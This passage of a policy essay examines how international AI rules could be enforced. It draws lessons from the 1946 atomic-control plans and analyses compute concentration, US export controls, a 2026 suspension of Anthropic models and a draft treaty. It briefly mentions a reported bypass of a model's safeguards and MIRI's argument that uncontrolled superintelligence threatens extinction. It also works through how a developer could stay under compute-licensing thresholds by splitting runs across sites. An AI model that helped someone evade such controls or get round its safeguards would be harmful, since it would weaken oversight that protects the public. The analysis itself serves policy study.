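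At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The service returned four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of one's data. Google changed how it displays search results in September 2026, two months after the Commission fined it €890 million under another digital law, etailment reported. Both companies made fairly cheap changes to products they were already selling, so neither case shows what a company would do if the EU asked it to hold back its best model.

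A ban on American models would also hurt the EU, because European companies and governments use them, including for defence against cyberattacks. In July 2026, *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described the Commission as relying on negotiated access to them. The US can also cut off the supply. In June, Anthropic cut off access to two powerful models to comply with a US national security order, and Virkkunen protested that Europe was not a "security risk" (*EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, The Star, 2026). Europeans are often the ones asking for access to the most capable models. President Trump has also accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, so a large fine could bring retaliation against European exports.

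### Whether the model travels

Several regions have copied the EU's institutions. The Southern African Development Community set up a tribunal whose rulings national courts were supposed to enforce. In 2008 it ruled that Zimbabwe had unlawfully seized farms from Mike Campbell and other white farmers. Zimbabwe's government ignored the ruling, and its High Court refused to register it on the ground that doing so would be contrary to public policy. South African judges did enforce an order for legal costs, and in 2015 a Cape Town house owned by the Zimbabwean government was auctioned. By then the region's leaders had suspended the tribunal and agreed to close it to individuals. The legal texts were not very different from Europe's. But the tribunal could not rely on independent judges in Zimbabwe and had no budget from which to deduct a penalty, so the other governments found it easier to abandon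 the court than to confront a neighbour.

In Europe the three supports strengthen each other. A government that defies the courts risks losing its EU money, and one that left the EU to escape both pressures would lose its place in the market. Only the United Kingdom has accepted that loss, in 2020. Few groups of states elsewhere have even two of these supports. The United States and China, whose companies build the leading models, share none of them with each other or with the EU. Neither receives payments that anyone could withhold, and it is hard to imagine judges in either country setting aside a national law because of a foreign court's interpretation of a treaty.

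Law that acts on companies is easier to copy outside the EU, because it needs only a market that companies want to sell in and a government able to shut them out of it. Other large economies could adopt similar rules, and a provider would find it harder to give up several markets than one. Such rules apply only to what companies sell abroad, so they do not cover a model that a company or government keeps for its own use at home.

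The EU's aims outside its borders have been modest. It backs a proposal by Finland and Norway, with 20 other signatories, for an international body on AI safety (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The body would have a monitoring role, but the proposal as reported gives it no power to fine anyone or take a model off the market.

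## The 1946 plan for an international atomic authority

In 1946 the United States proposed an international body far more powerful than the AI monitoring body that Finland and Norway have in mind. It would have owned the world's uranium and run every plant, in any country, that could make bomb material. Some proposals for internationally owned AI data centers borrow from this design. The Americans who drew up the plan had first tried to make inspection work, but gave up.

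### Why the consultants rejected inspection

In January 1946 the UN set up an Atomic Energy Commission to find ways of keeping atomic energy peaceful. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson was assigned to prepare the American position, and it gave most of the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, chaired the group. J. Robert Oppenheimer had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, and the other three were executives of telephone, chemical and electrical companies. They finished in about seven weeks, and their report became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

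*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) began with the plan most people then favoured, to ban the bomb and send inspectors to check compliance. Inspection would be difficult because peaceful and military work are nearly the same through most of their stages. A reactor that produces power also produces plutonium, and a plant that enriches uranium for fuel can enrich it for weapons. If governments owned such plants, inspectors would have to establish what each government meant to do with the output.

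Inspection would take a great many people. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single plant that enriched uranium by diffusion. These inspectors would have to question people of any rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. The consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. They also doubted that good engineers would take the job, and compared the likely recruits to the agents who had enforced Prohibition. Inspectors who did no research of their own would soon fall behind, and could not search intelligently for kinds of factories they had never heard of.

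The consultants worried even more about rivalry between governments. A government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat too, and each inspection would publicly challenge a nation's good faith. The consultants concluded unanimously that inspection could not provide security as long as nations ran the dangerous plants themselves.

### International ownership

The consultants proposed taking those plants away from governments. An Atomic Development Authority, linked to the UN, would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and of thorium, a metal that a reactor can turn into bomb material. It would also run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and reactors that made plutonium, and only it could do research on atomic explosives.

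This made breaches much easier to recognise. An inspector would no longer have to determine what a uranium mine was for, because any mine that did not belong to the authority would be illegal. Opening one would be what the consultants called a "red light". Geology also seemed to help, because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and experts believed that rich ores occurred in only a few places.

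The consultants wanted to leave as much as possible to governments and private firms. Hospitals and laboratories could use radioactive materials, and countries could run small research reactors and certain power reactors under licence, with fuel leased from the authority. Power reactors use up their fuel, so if a country broke the terms, the authority could presumably have put pressure on it by withholding new supplies. The authority's own reactors would still have produced about half of all atomic power, because the licensed reactors needed material that only the authority's dangerous ones could make.

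The plan still included some inspection, mainly to look for secret mines. If the authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to an international court, which could then ask the government concerned for access. The consultants did not explain what would happen if the government refused.

### Spreading the plants among rivals

Every plant would have a host state with its own police and army. In 1946 all the large plants were in the United States, so other countries had to trust American intentions or start secret programmes. The consultants did not think the authority could defend a plant against its host, and they wrote that a UN guard could be "little more than a token".

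The consultants relied instead on the location of plants and stocks, which the authority's charter would spread among countries to keep a strategic balance. If one state seized the plants on its territory, other states could respond by taking over similar plants on theirs. The seizure would also be an unmistakable warning. They thought the seizing state would then need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect the outcome of a war.

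How much a warning helps a state depends partly on where the plants are. Suppose state A seizes its plants and needs 12 months to make bombs, and its rival, state B, takes one month to react. If B has no plants, it needs five years to build a bomb programme from nothing, a period Acheson's committee used as an illustration.

| Situation | B's warning before A has bombs | Time until B has bombs | A's lead |
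|---|---|---|---|
| Plants only in A | 12 months | 61 months | 49 months |
| Plants in both states | 12 months | 13 months | 1 month |
| Plants in both, but secret preparation saves A six months | 6 months | 13 months | 7 months |

Spreading the plants reduces A's lead from four years to a month, but it does not lengthen the warning. That depends on the design of the plants and on how much usable material is stored, since a state that seized a stock of pure plutonium would only have to shape it into bombs. The consultants therefore wanted stocks kept small and the material "denatured", meaning mixed with something that made it useless for weapons until a large and complicated plant had removed it. They estimated that a state would need two or three years to make a few bombs from the fuel of one licensed power reactor.

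One drawback of the arrangement was that the large plants would go to countries chosen for strategic reasons, even if others needed the electricity more, though the host country could choose the site and would receive the power. Another was that it protected only states that had plants or had allies with plants. A small country with neither would have received only a warning.

### Baruch's penalties

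President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the UN commission. Baruch kept most of the design but thought it lacked punishment. His speech of 14 June 1946, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for penalties "as immediate and certain in their execution as possible" for five offences:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb
- possessing or separating material fit for one
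- seizing a plant or other property that the authority owned or licensed
- deliberately interfering with the authority's work
- running a dangerous project without a licence

The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that automatic punishment went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended. Baruch also insisted that no Security Council veto should protect a violator in atomic matters. His reason was again warning time, since he thought a state that seized a plant might have a bomb in 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate. Delegates applauded, but Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that many privately criticised the veto clause as "unrealistic".

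Baruch's change affected who would decide the response to a breach, but not who would carry it out. He didn't specify whose army would act, and the authority would have employed engineers and geologists rather than soldiers. The UN had none of the troops planned under Article 43 of its Charter. If the Soviet Union had seized a plant near the Urals, the Security Council could have voted to punish it, but only the United States and its allies could have tried to retake the plant, by going to war.

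The veto also mattered less than Baruch implied. Even if a veto blocked the Security Council, governments could still break off trade or prepare to defend themselves. The consultants had counted on this, writing that other nations could respond "alone or in concert". Abolishing the veto would have made such a response more legitimate and perhaps quicker, and it would have bound states that preferred to stay out. These gains were real but modest for a clause that asked the Soviet Union to give up its main protection in the UN.

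Baruch also suggested punishing individuals, as the Allies were then doing with German leaders at Nuremberg. But the Allies held those defendants because they had conquered Germany.

### Which came first

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June by proposing a much simpler treaty. States would ban the production, possession and use of atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months, and pass laws to punish violators. American critics said that this left enforcement to the violator's own government. Gromyko answered on 31 July that the Security Council could also impose sanctions, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. The Soviet Union would have kept its veto in the Council, so it could have blocked them. Gromyko also said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

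The two governments disagreed most about the order of events. Baruch offered to stop making bombs and dispose of existing ones once the control system was working and the penalties were in place, but Gromyko wanted the bombs gone first.

Whether disarmament or control came first, one side would have been exposed. If the United States had destroyed its bombs first, it would have had no way to know whether the Soviet Union was building some. If control had come first, the Soviet Union would have admitted foreign surveyors and given up its own programme while the Americans kept their bombs and had a large say in when the system was good enough. Going by stages, as the Americans proposed, would have reduced the risk at each step but not removed it. The Soviet Union could not have taken back what foreigners had learned about its mines and factories, whereas American scientists would still have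 known how to build a bomb after the last one was scrapped. The consultants had told their own government that if the plan collapsed during the transition, the United States would "at all times be in a favorable position".

In the autumn the Soviet side became slightly more open to inspection. One of its scientific advisers, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned in October that Moscow looked weak because it seemed to oppose any inspection. Soviet cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that on 9 November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council's system. However, Moscow did not accept international ownership or the loss of its veto.

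At the end of December, ten members of the commission voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. According to a news report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, Gromyko again asked that morning for an early treaty against the bomb, while the majority put the ban inside a single treaty covering all forms of control. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, and the plan had effectively failed by early 1947.

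The table compares the three designs.

| Step | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposals of 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the rule | Treaty and the authority's charter | Treaty and the authority's charter | Treaty banning the weapons |
| Detects a breach | The authority, mainly through its own operations | The authority, mainly through its own operations | At first left open; later inspectors under the Security Council |
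| Declares it | Left open | UN, with no veto | Governments, or the Council with a veto |
| Decides the response | Other states, alone or together | Treaty sets penalties in advance; no veto | Governments, or the Council with a veto |
| Carries it out | States | States | States |

### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that more than one of its causes would have been enough. They point to growing mistrust since early 1945 and to conflicts of interest around the world. They also find that the American government had lost whatever hope it had in international control by the middle of 1946, about when Baruch gave his speech. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, recounts that Oppenheimer later described the Baruch Plan as "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement".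 Oppenheimer also blamed Washington for working through UN committees instead of approaching Soviet leaders directly.

The American monopoly made both sides less flexible. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, says Washington would not surrender the bomb without adequate controls because American soldiers were going home while a large Soviet army stayed in Europe. Soviet leaders saw this caution as a plan to keep the monopoly. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said so at the UN in October and warned that the United States might soon not be the only country with atomic bombs. The United States had not helped its case by exploding two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, during the negotiations.

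The Soviet bomb programme is probably the most important reason the plan failed. Stalin had made it an emergency project in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up the American ones. This is one man's recollection, but the cables are consistent with it. In them, Stalin and Molotov work carefully on their public position and give no sign that they considered stopping work on the bomb.

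If that is right, the veto clause had more effect on how the plan failed than on whether it failed. Summerscales writes that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson–Lilienthal report but rejected Baruch's version at once. The clause did make rejection easier, because the Soviet Union could expect to lose most votes in the UN, as the vote of ten to none with two abstentions confirmed. Without a veto, that majority could have authorised action against it. But even the original report would have placed Soviet uranium under an international authority and ended the Soviet bomb project, and there is little evidence that Stalin would have agreed to either.

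### Whether the design would have worked

Some of the plan's technical assumptions did not last. By the 1950s prospectors had found that uranium was far more abundant than experts had thought, which, as Summerscales notes, made control of the mines unworkable. Denaturing also offered less safety than the report suggested. Within weeks, public questions about it led General Leslie Groves, who had headed the wartime bomb project, to convene the project's leading scientists, according to the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Baruch told the UN in June that the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing. It works fairly well for uranium but badly for plutonium, and in 1962 the United States exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium.

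The consultants had also counted on secret programmes being too big to hide. The enrichment plants of 1946 were enormous and used huge amounts of electricity. The consultants expected this to continue, but cautioned that it was "not a law of nature". Gas centrifuges later made it possible to enrich uranium in fairly small buildings, some of them underground, as in Iran. An authority that did its own research might have noticed centrifuges early, as the consultants intended, but it would still have had to find the buildings.

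Hydrogen bombs would have weakened the reasoning about warning time. The consultants thought that people might never learn to reproduce the sun's fusion reactions on earth, but American scientists did so in a bomb six years later. Controlling uranium and plutonium would still have been valuable, because a hydrogen bomb needs one of them to set it off. However, the consultants' estimate of a year or more was for making enough ordinary bombs to influence a war, and Baruch presumed that no nation would start a war with only one. A handful of hydrogen bombs could destroy a rival's largest cities, so a state could have enough of them much sooner.

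Spreading the plants across countries would have worked best against a single government that turned aggressive while the others were calm, and less well in a crisis between two host countries that both expected war. Each would know that the first to seize its plants would gain a lead, which could be large if the other hesitated. Each might therefore seize its plants as a precaution, and the warning would come from both countries at once.

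The alternative was an arms race. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and it and the United States went on to build tens of thousands of weapons. By the 1960s their missiles could reach each other's territory within about half an hour. Even a few months' warning, with no finished bombs in anyone's hands, would have been much safer. But each plant would have stayed international only as long as its host country allowed, and the authority's engineers could only have reported a seizure.

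## Where AI compute is and who can shut it down

In 1946 all the large atomic plants were in the United States, so the proposed international authority could have obtained them only if the American government handed them over. Most AI hardware is also in the United States today, and much of the rest belongs to American companies or contains American chips. In June 2026 the American government cut off two AI models worldwide within hours, but it has had much more trouble keeping chips away from China.

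### Chips, power and buildings

Compute is the computing capacity developers use to train and run AI models. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it takes, and a chip's speed is the number it can do per second.

Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a chip that Nvidia, the leading American designer, launched in 2022. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, divides a chip's top speed in 8-bit operations, a fast and fairly coarse kind of arithmetic, by the H100's. A chip twice as fast as the H100 counts as two. The unit is imperfect because real performance also depends on the task and, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, on memory and software. By May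 2026 the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

A large number of working AI chips is much harder to hide than a single chip. An Nvidia H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to 70 megawatts before cooling, roughly as much as 50,000 American homes. The owner needs land, cooling equipment and a grid connection, and usually needs permits for all three. The host country's government therefore knows about the site before it opens and can cut off its electricity afterwards.

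Outsiders can see much of this too. The explorer described in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and building permits, and in September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. Epoch has also estimated that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American site. But the explorer still doesn't cover more than half of the world's AI compute, and a satellite image of a cooling plant doesn't show what the site's computers are training.

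### Location, ownership and supply

The newest figures on where AI compute is located come from customs and production records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported in October 2026 that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, relays Epoch's yearly figures, which put the American share at 60 to 63 percent in 2022–24 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

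An older count by Epoch AI, which covered only large clusters of chips, put the United States' share of AI compute at about three quarters in May 2025 and China's at 15 percent. China's share is less certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the cluster data for China as a lower bound, because they include only verified systems, and customs records can miss smuggled chips.

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A similar share, 72 percent, is located in the United States, but it is not all the same compute, because the five companies have data centers abroad and other firms own chips in the United States. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most developers of the leading models do not own the chips they train on.

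The supply chain is even more concentrated. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most AI chips. TSMC prints its finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. ASML does not ship these machines to China, according to Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. Epoch estimates that Huawei, China's main producer of AI chips, will make less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

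Location, ownership and supply give states different kinds of leverage.

| Source of leverage | States that have it | What they can do | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | The host state, most often the United States | Inspect a site, cut its power, send police | Enter a site in another country |
| Ownership | The owner's home state, again mostly the United States | Order a company to switch off its chips, even abroad | Give orders to foreign owners |
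| Supply | Mainly the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands | Refuse new chips, machines and spare parts | Switch off ordinary chips already delivered |

Withholding new chips puts pressure on a country slowly at first, because the country keeps the chips it already has. But the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If that growth continued, the country's share of the world's total AI computing power would halve in about nine months.

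The United States also has some control over what factories abroad produce, because its export rules cover many foreign chips made with American technology. After it tightened those rules in November 2026, TSMC and the South Korean company Samsung paused shipments to several Chinese firms. The United States needs its allies' help to control chipmaking machines. In 2023 it extended its own controls to more types of equipment, apparently to match Dutch and Japanese restrictions, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes.

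In the Gulf states, the power to shut down AI compute is split between the host governments and the United States. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a data center campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually use 5 gigawatts. An Emirati company is building it, and American companies are to run much of it, using American-designed chips. The Emirati government could close the site by force. The US government could order the American companies to stop work and could block further chip shipments, since exporters need a US license to ship advanced chips to most of the Middle East (Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*).

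### Few governments would have to act

This concentration makes enforcement through national authorities look more feasible for AI than for most things treaties try to control. UN sanctions depend on customs officers in every country, and a treaty on air pollution depends on inspectors at thousands of power stations. The United States and China together host about 82 percent of AI compute. American law also applies to the five companies that own most of the world's chips, wherever the chips are. If the two governments agreed on a rule, they could apply it to most AI compute through agencies they already have, and a few smaller host countries would have to enforce it on the rest.

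The problem of the ten states, each waiting for another to contribute, would also be smaller, because the United States could stop most large-scale AI work without anyone's help. If it felt threatened enough, it would have reason to do so even if others contributed nothing.

However, a rule that depends on so few governments fails if one of them refuses. Any of 125 member states can arrest a suspect wanted by the International Criminal Court, so a fugitive has to avoid all of them, but only the United States can send police into a data center in Texas. An international body could not force it to, and both the United States and China can veto action by the UN Security Council. Threatening to exclude the country that designs most of the chips would also have little force. The states that supply it have some leverage, because a Dutch ban on selling new chipmaking machines to TSMC would eventually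 slow the growth of American compute. But the ban would hurt Taiwan and the Netherlands immediately, and existing data centers would keep running.

In practice, the host governments would decide which breaches got a response.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government used this kind of power for its own purposes in June 2026. Anthropic had just released two models that were unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 could be used for more advanced security work.

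At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains.

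The two sides disagreed about the danger. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, had reported a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the method could make the model work as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor flaws, which researchers already knew about and other public models could also find. Rozenshtein (2026) sets out both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* and regards the facts as unclear.

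The Commerce Department acted under export control law, which lets it send a company an "is informed" letter, a notice that certain exports now need a licence. Such a letter takes effect at once and needs no public consultation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in it:

- a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security
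- a regulation against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia

Lawyers doubted that these grounds were sufficient. The second ground concerns particular countries, but the order covered foreigners from everywhere. It was also unclear whether anyone had exported anything. When someone in Toronto uses Fable, they send a question and receive an answer, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the existing law did not cover it.

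Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the government might answer. The government could argue that access amounts to handing over the technology, because users can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the replies. But the same regulations let companies show foreigners in the United States a program's machine-readable code, even though a determined engineer can work out the source code from it. By analogy, the chance of someone copying a model should not turn ordinary use into an export. On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order annulled.

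The government began to restore access before any court had settled the question. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, mainly American ones that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". On the same day, at the government's request, another developer released its new models to a small group of partners first.

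DW reported that Lutnick lifted the remaining controls after Anthropic promised, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them. According to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, the suspension ended 18 days after the order.

Amazon had detected the problem, and the Commerce Department acted alone from there. Anthropic carried out the order itself, so no official had to enter a data center. The company was subject to American courts, and a wilful breach of export law can carry a sentence of up to 20 years in prison. The European Commission, by contrast, was still sending questionnaires four months after it got its powers over AI models.

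The order came quickly partly because there were few checks on it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global (2026)). The order also protected only American security. Allied governments and companies that were using the models to defend their networks lost access without warning, and Washington chose the first organisations to get one of the models back.

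The method has limits even for the United States. The order worked because Anthropic kept the models' weights on servers it controlled. If the company had published them for anyone to download, the order would have come too late. The order also stopped people from using two finished models but did not stop Anthropic from training the next one. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that strict controls encourage buyers to turn to foreign suppliers, even inferior ones, and so reduce the number of users a later order could reach.

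### Smuggled chips

Since October 2022 the United States has banned sales of the most advanced AI chips to China without a licence. Smugglers get around the ban by having a company in a third country buy the chips and send them on. In the largest known case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of selling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company, which passed much of it on to China.

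Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about a third of China's compute at the time, but only about 3 percent of the world's. Epoch made the estimate in two ways:

1. It added up the publicly alleged cases, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then allowed for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody had noticed. This gave a median of about 530,000.
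2. It multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each probably sold, using reporters' interviews and photographs. This gave about 700,000.

The combined median is close to the second figure because both estimates have a long upper tail, and averaging such estimates raises the median.

The largest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Epoch assumes it is between 10 and 80 percent, with a median of 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Earlier estimates by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and by the newsletter ChinaTalk fall within Epoch's range. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be, because ChinaTalk started from the think tank's figure and Epoch borrowed part of its method.

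American officials can prosecute exporters at home but cannot police buyers abroad. Reselling these chips is legal in China, so Chinese authorities have no reason to stop it. Officials in transit countries may not look hard for smuggling either. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. One $120 million Chinese order was large enough to require an on-site inspection by Nvidia staff, but the deal is still on Epoch's list of alleged smuggling.

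### Rented chips

A Chinese company can also rent chips that stay in another country. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips after the American controls began, partly because their data centers could serve Chinese customers. Renting was generally thought to be legal, but the Commerce Department now maintains that its rules have forbidden it since 2023.

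ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips made up about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026. They made up about a third (1.2 million H100-equivalents) of the compute Chinese firms could use to train the most advanced models, because rented chips tend to be in larger clusters. About 94 percent of the foreign compute that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Malaysia hosts these sites, Chinese companies use them, and the United States controls the supply of chips. A count of compute by location would miss the Chinese share entirely.

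The US government responded with a rule that took effect in November 2026. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data center abroad now needs a licence if the center gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 H100s. The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, a requirement that already applied to some 40 other countries (Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026)).

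American police can't enter a data center in Johor, Malaysia, so the United States enforces the rule by restricting access to chips. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, and those that fail to get one may lose access to new American chips. That is a serious threat to a business that has to keep replacing its hardware. Malaysia has also begun to help. Its trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

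The rule exempts chips used only for recommending products or videos, and a company could claim that exemption for chips it uses for something else. As written, the rule also does not cover Chinese firms that rent chips inside the United States. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, but its effect depends on the Commerce Department. Critics accuse Commerce of delaying a crackdown on smuggling, and ChinaTalk doubts whether it will enforce the rule. Using a rough model, ChinaTalk estimates that each additional tenth of China's rented compute the rule stops would put the growth of China's most advanced compute a little over a month behind by the end of 2028.

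### How few chips a training run needs

All these controls target large amounts of hardware, but a patient developer can train a fairly capable model with much less. The time a training run takes is

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × useful FLOP per second per chip).

Suppose an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second and the training run needs 10²⁴ FLOP. That speed is about 40 percent of the chip's maximum in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, since chips are idle much of the time until data arrives. The run would use slightly more compute than Meta used for the largest of its Llama 2 models in 2023. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced at 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times as much as this run.

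With 1,000 chips, the run takes 29 days. With 16 chips, which fit in two servers and draw about as much power as a few electric ovens, it takes almost five years. A government might reasonably ignore anyone with 16 chips.

But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. The table is based on the assumption that the FLOP needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year.

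| When the run starts | FLOP for the same capability | Time with 1,000 chips | Time with 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁴ | 29 days | 5 years |
| In one year | 3.3 × 10²³ | 10 days | 20 months |
| In two years | 1.1 × 10²³ | 3 days | 7 months |
| In three years | 3.7 × 10²² | 1 day | 10 weeks |

On these assumptions, someone with 16 chips would finish sooner by waiting about a year and a half and then training for eleven months with the better methods. That would take about two and a half years in total, instead of five if they started now. This works only if others publish their methods, and actual progress could be faster or slower than threefold a year.

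Large developers benefit from the same improvements and keep adding chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. The owner of 16 chips therefore falls further behind the leading models each year, even while getting closer to any fixed level of capability. Control over large data centers can remain effective against dangers that only the newest models pose, but it becomes steadily less effective against a danger that begins at a particular level of capability, such as the ability to help design a pathogen. Fixed limits on the size of training runs, which some proposed agreements include, would weaken against such a danger in the same way.

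A Chinese company could stay below the licensing threshold in the November rule on rented chips by renting just under 750 H100s at one foreign site, and still complete the example run in about 39 days.

The company could also divide the work among several sites. Chips in a training run normally exchange results after every step, so developers keep them in one building with very fast connections. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for perhaps hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes, so an ordinary internet connection is enough. In 2024 the American company Prime Intellect trained a model this way on chips in several countries. The run used about 6 × 10²² FLOP, far less than the leading models need, and it is unclear how well the method works at their scale.

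The rule addresses this by adding together the chips at "linked data centers" that share a workload, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. But officials can apply that provision only if they know the sites are linked. Four sites just below the threshold, in four countries, could complete the example run in about ten days, and each host government would see only a modest data center with a foreign customer.

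## AI agreements that states would enforce

A few governments control most of the world's AI chips, and several proposals for an international AI agreement would leave enforcement to those governments. The most detailed is a draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, published in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would stop the development of more capable AI, perhaps for decades, and press every other country to do the same.

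Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that AI companies are on course to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every mental task, before anyone knows how to control it. They think this could well end in human extinction, and that even a 10 percent risk would justify halting development. They accept that the political will to do this does not exist yet.

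### What the draft forbids

The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a low limit. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much computation, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. A new run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, and either could refuse.

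Better methods would gradually undermine these limits, so the draft also bans research into more efficient training, training spread over many small sites, and better AI chips. Each country would have an agency to penalise researchers who broke the ban, and American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ around 5,000 researchers, which is few enough to keep track of. But they concede that a new approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers, so the research ban is probably the hardest rule to verify.

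Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council, which starts with only the United States and China as members, sets policy and can amend the treaty for everyone. It can take new action only if all its members agree. The Coalition Technical Body keeps the registers of chips and coordinates inspections. Its director can tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Any council member can veto the technical body's decisions.

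### Finding the chips

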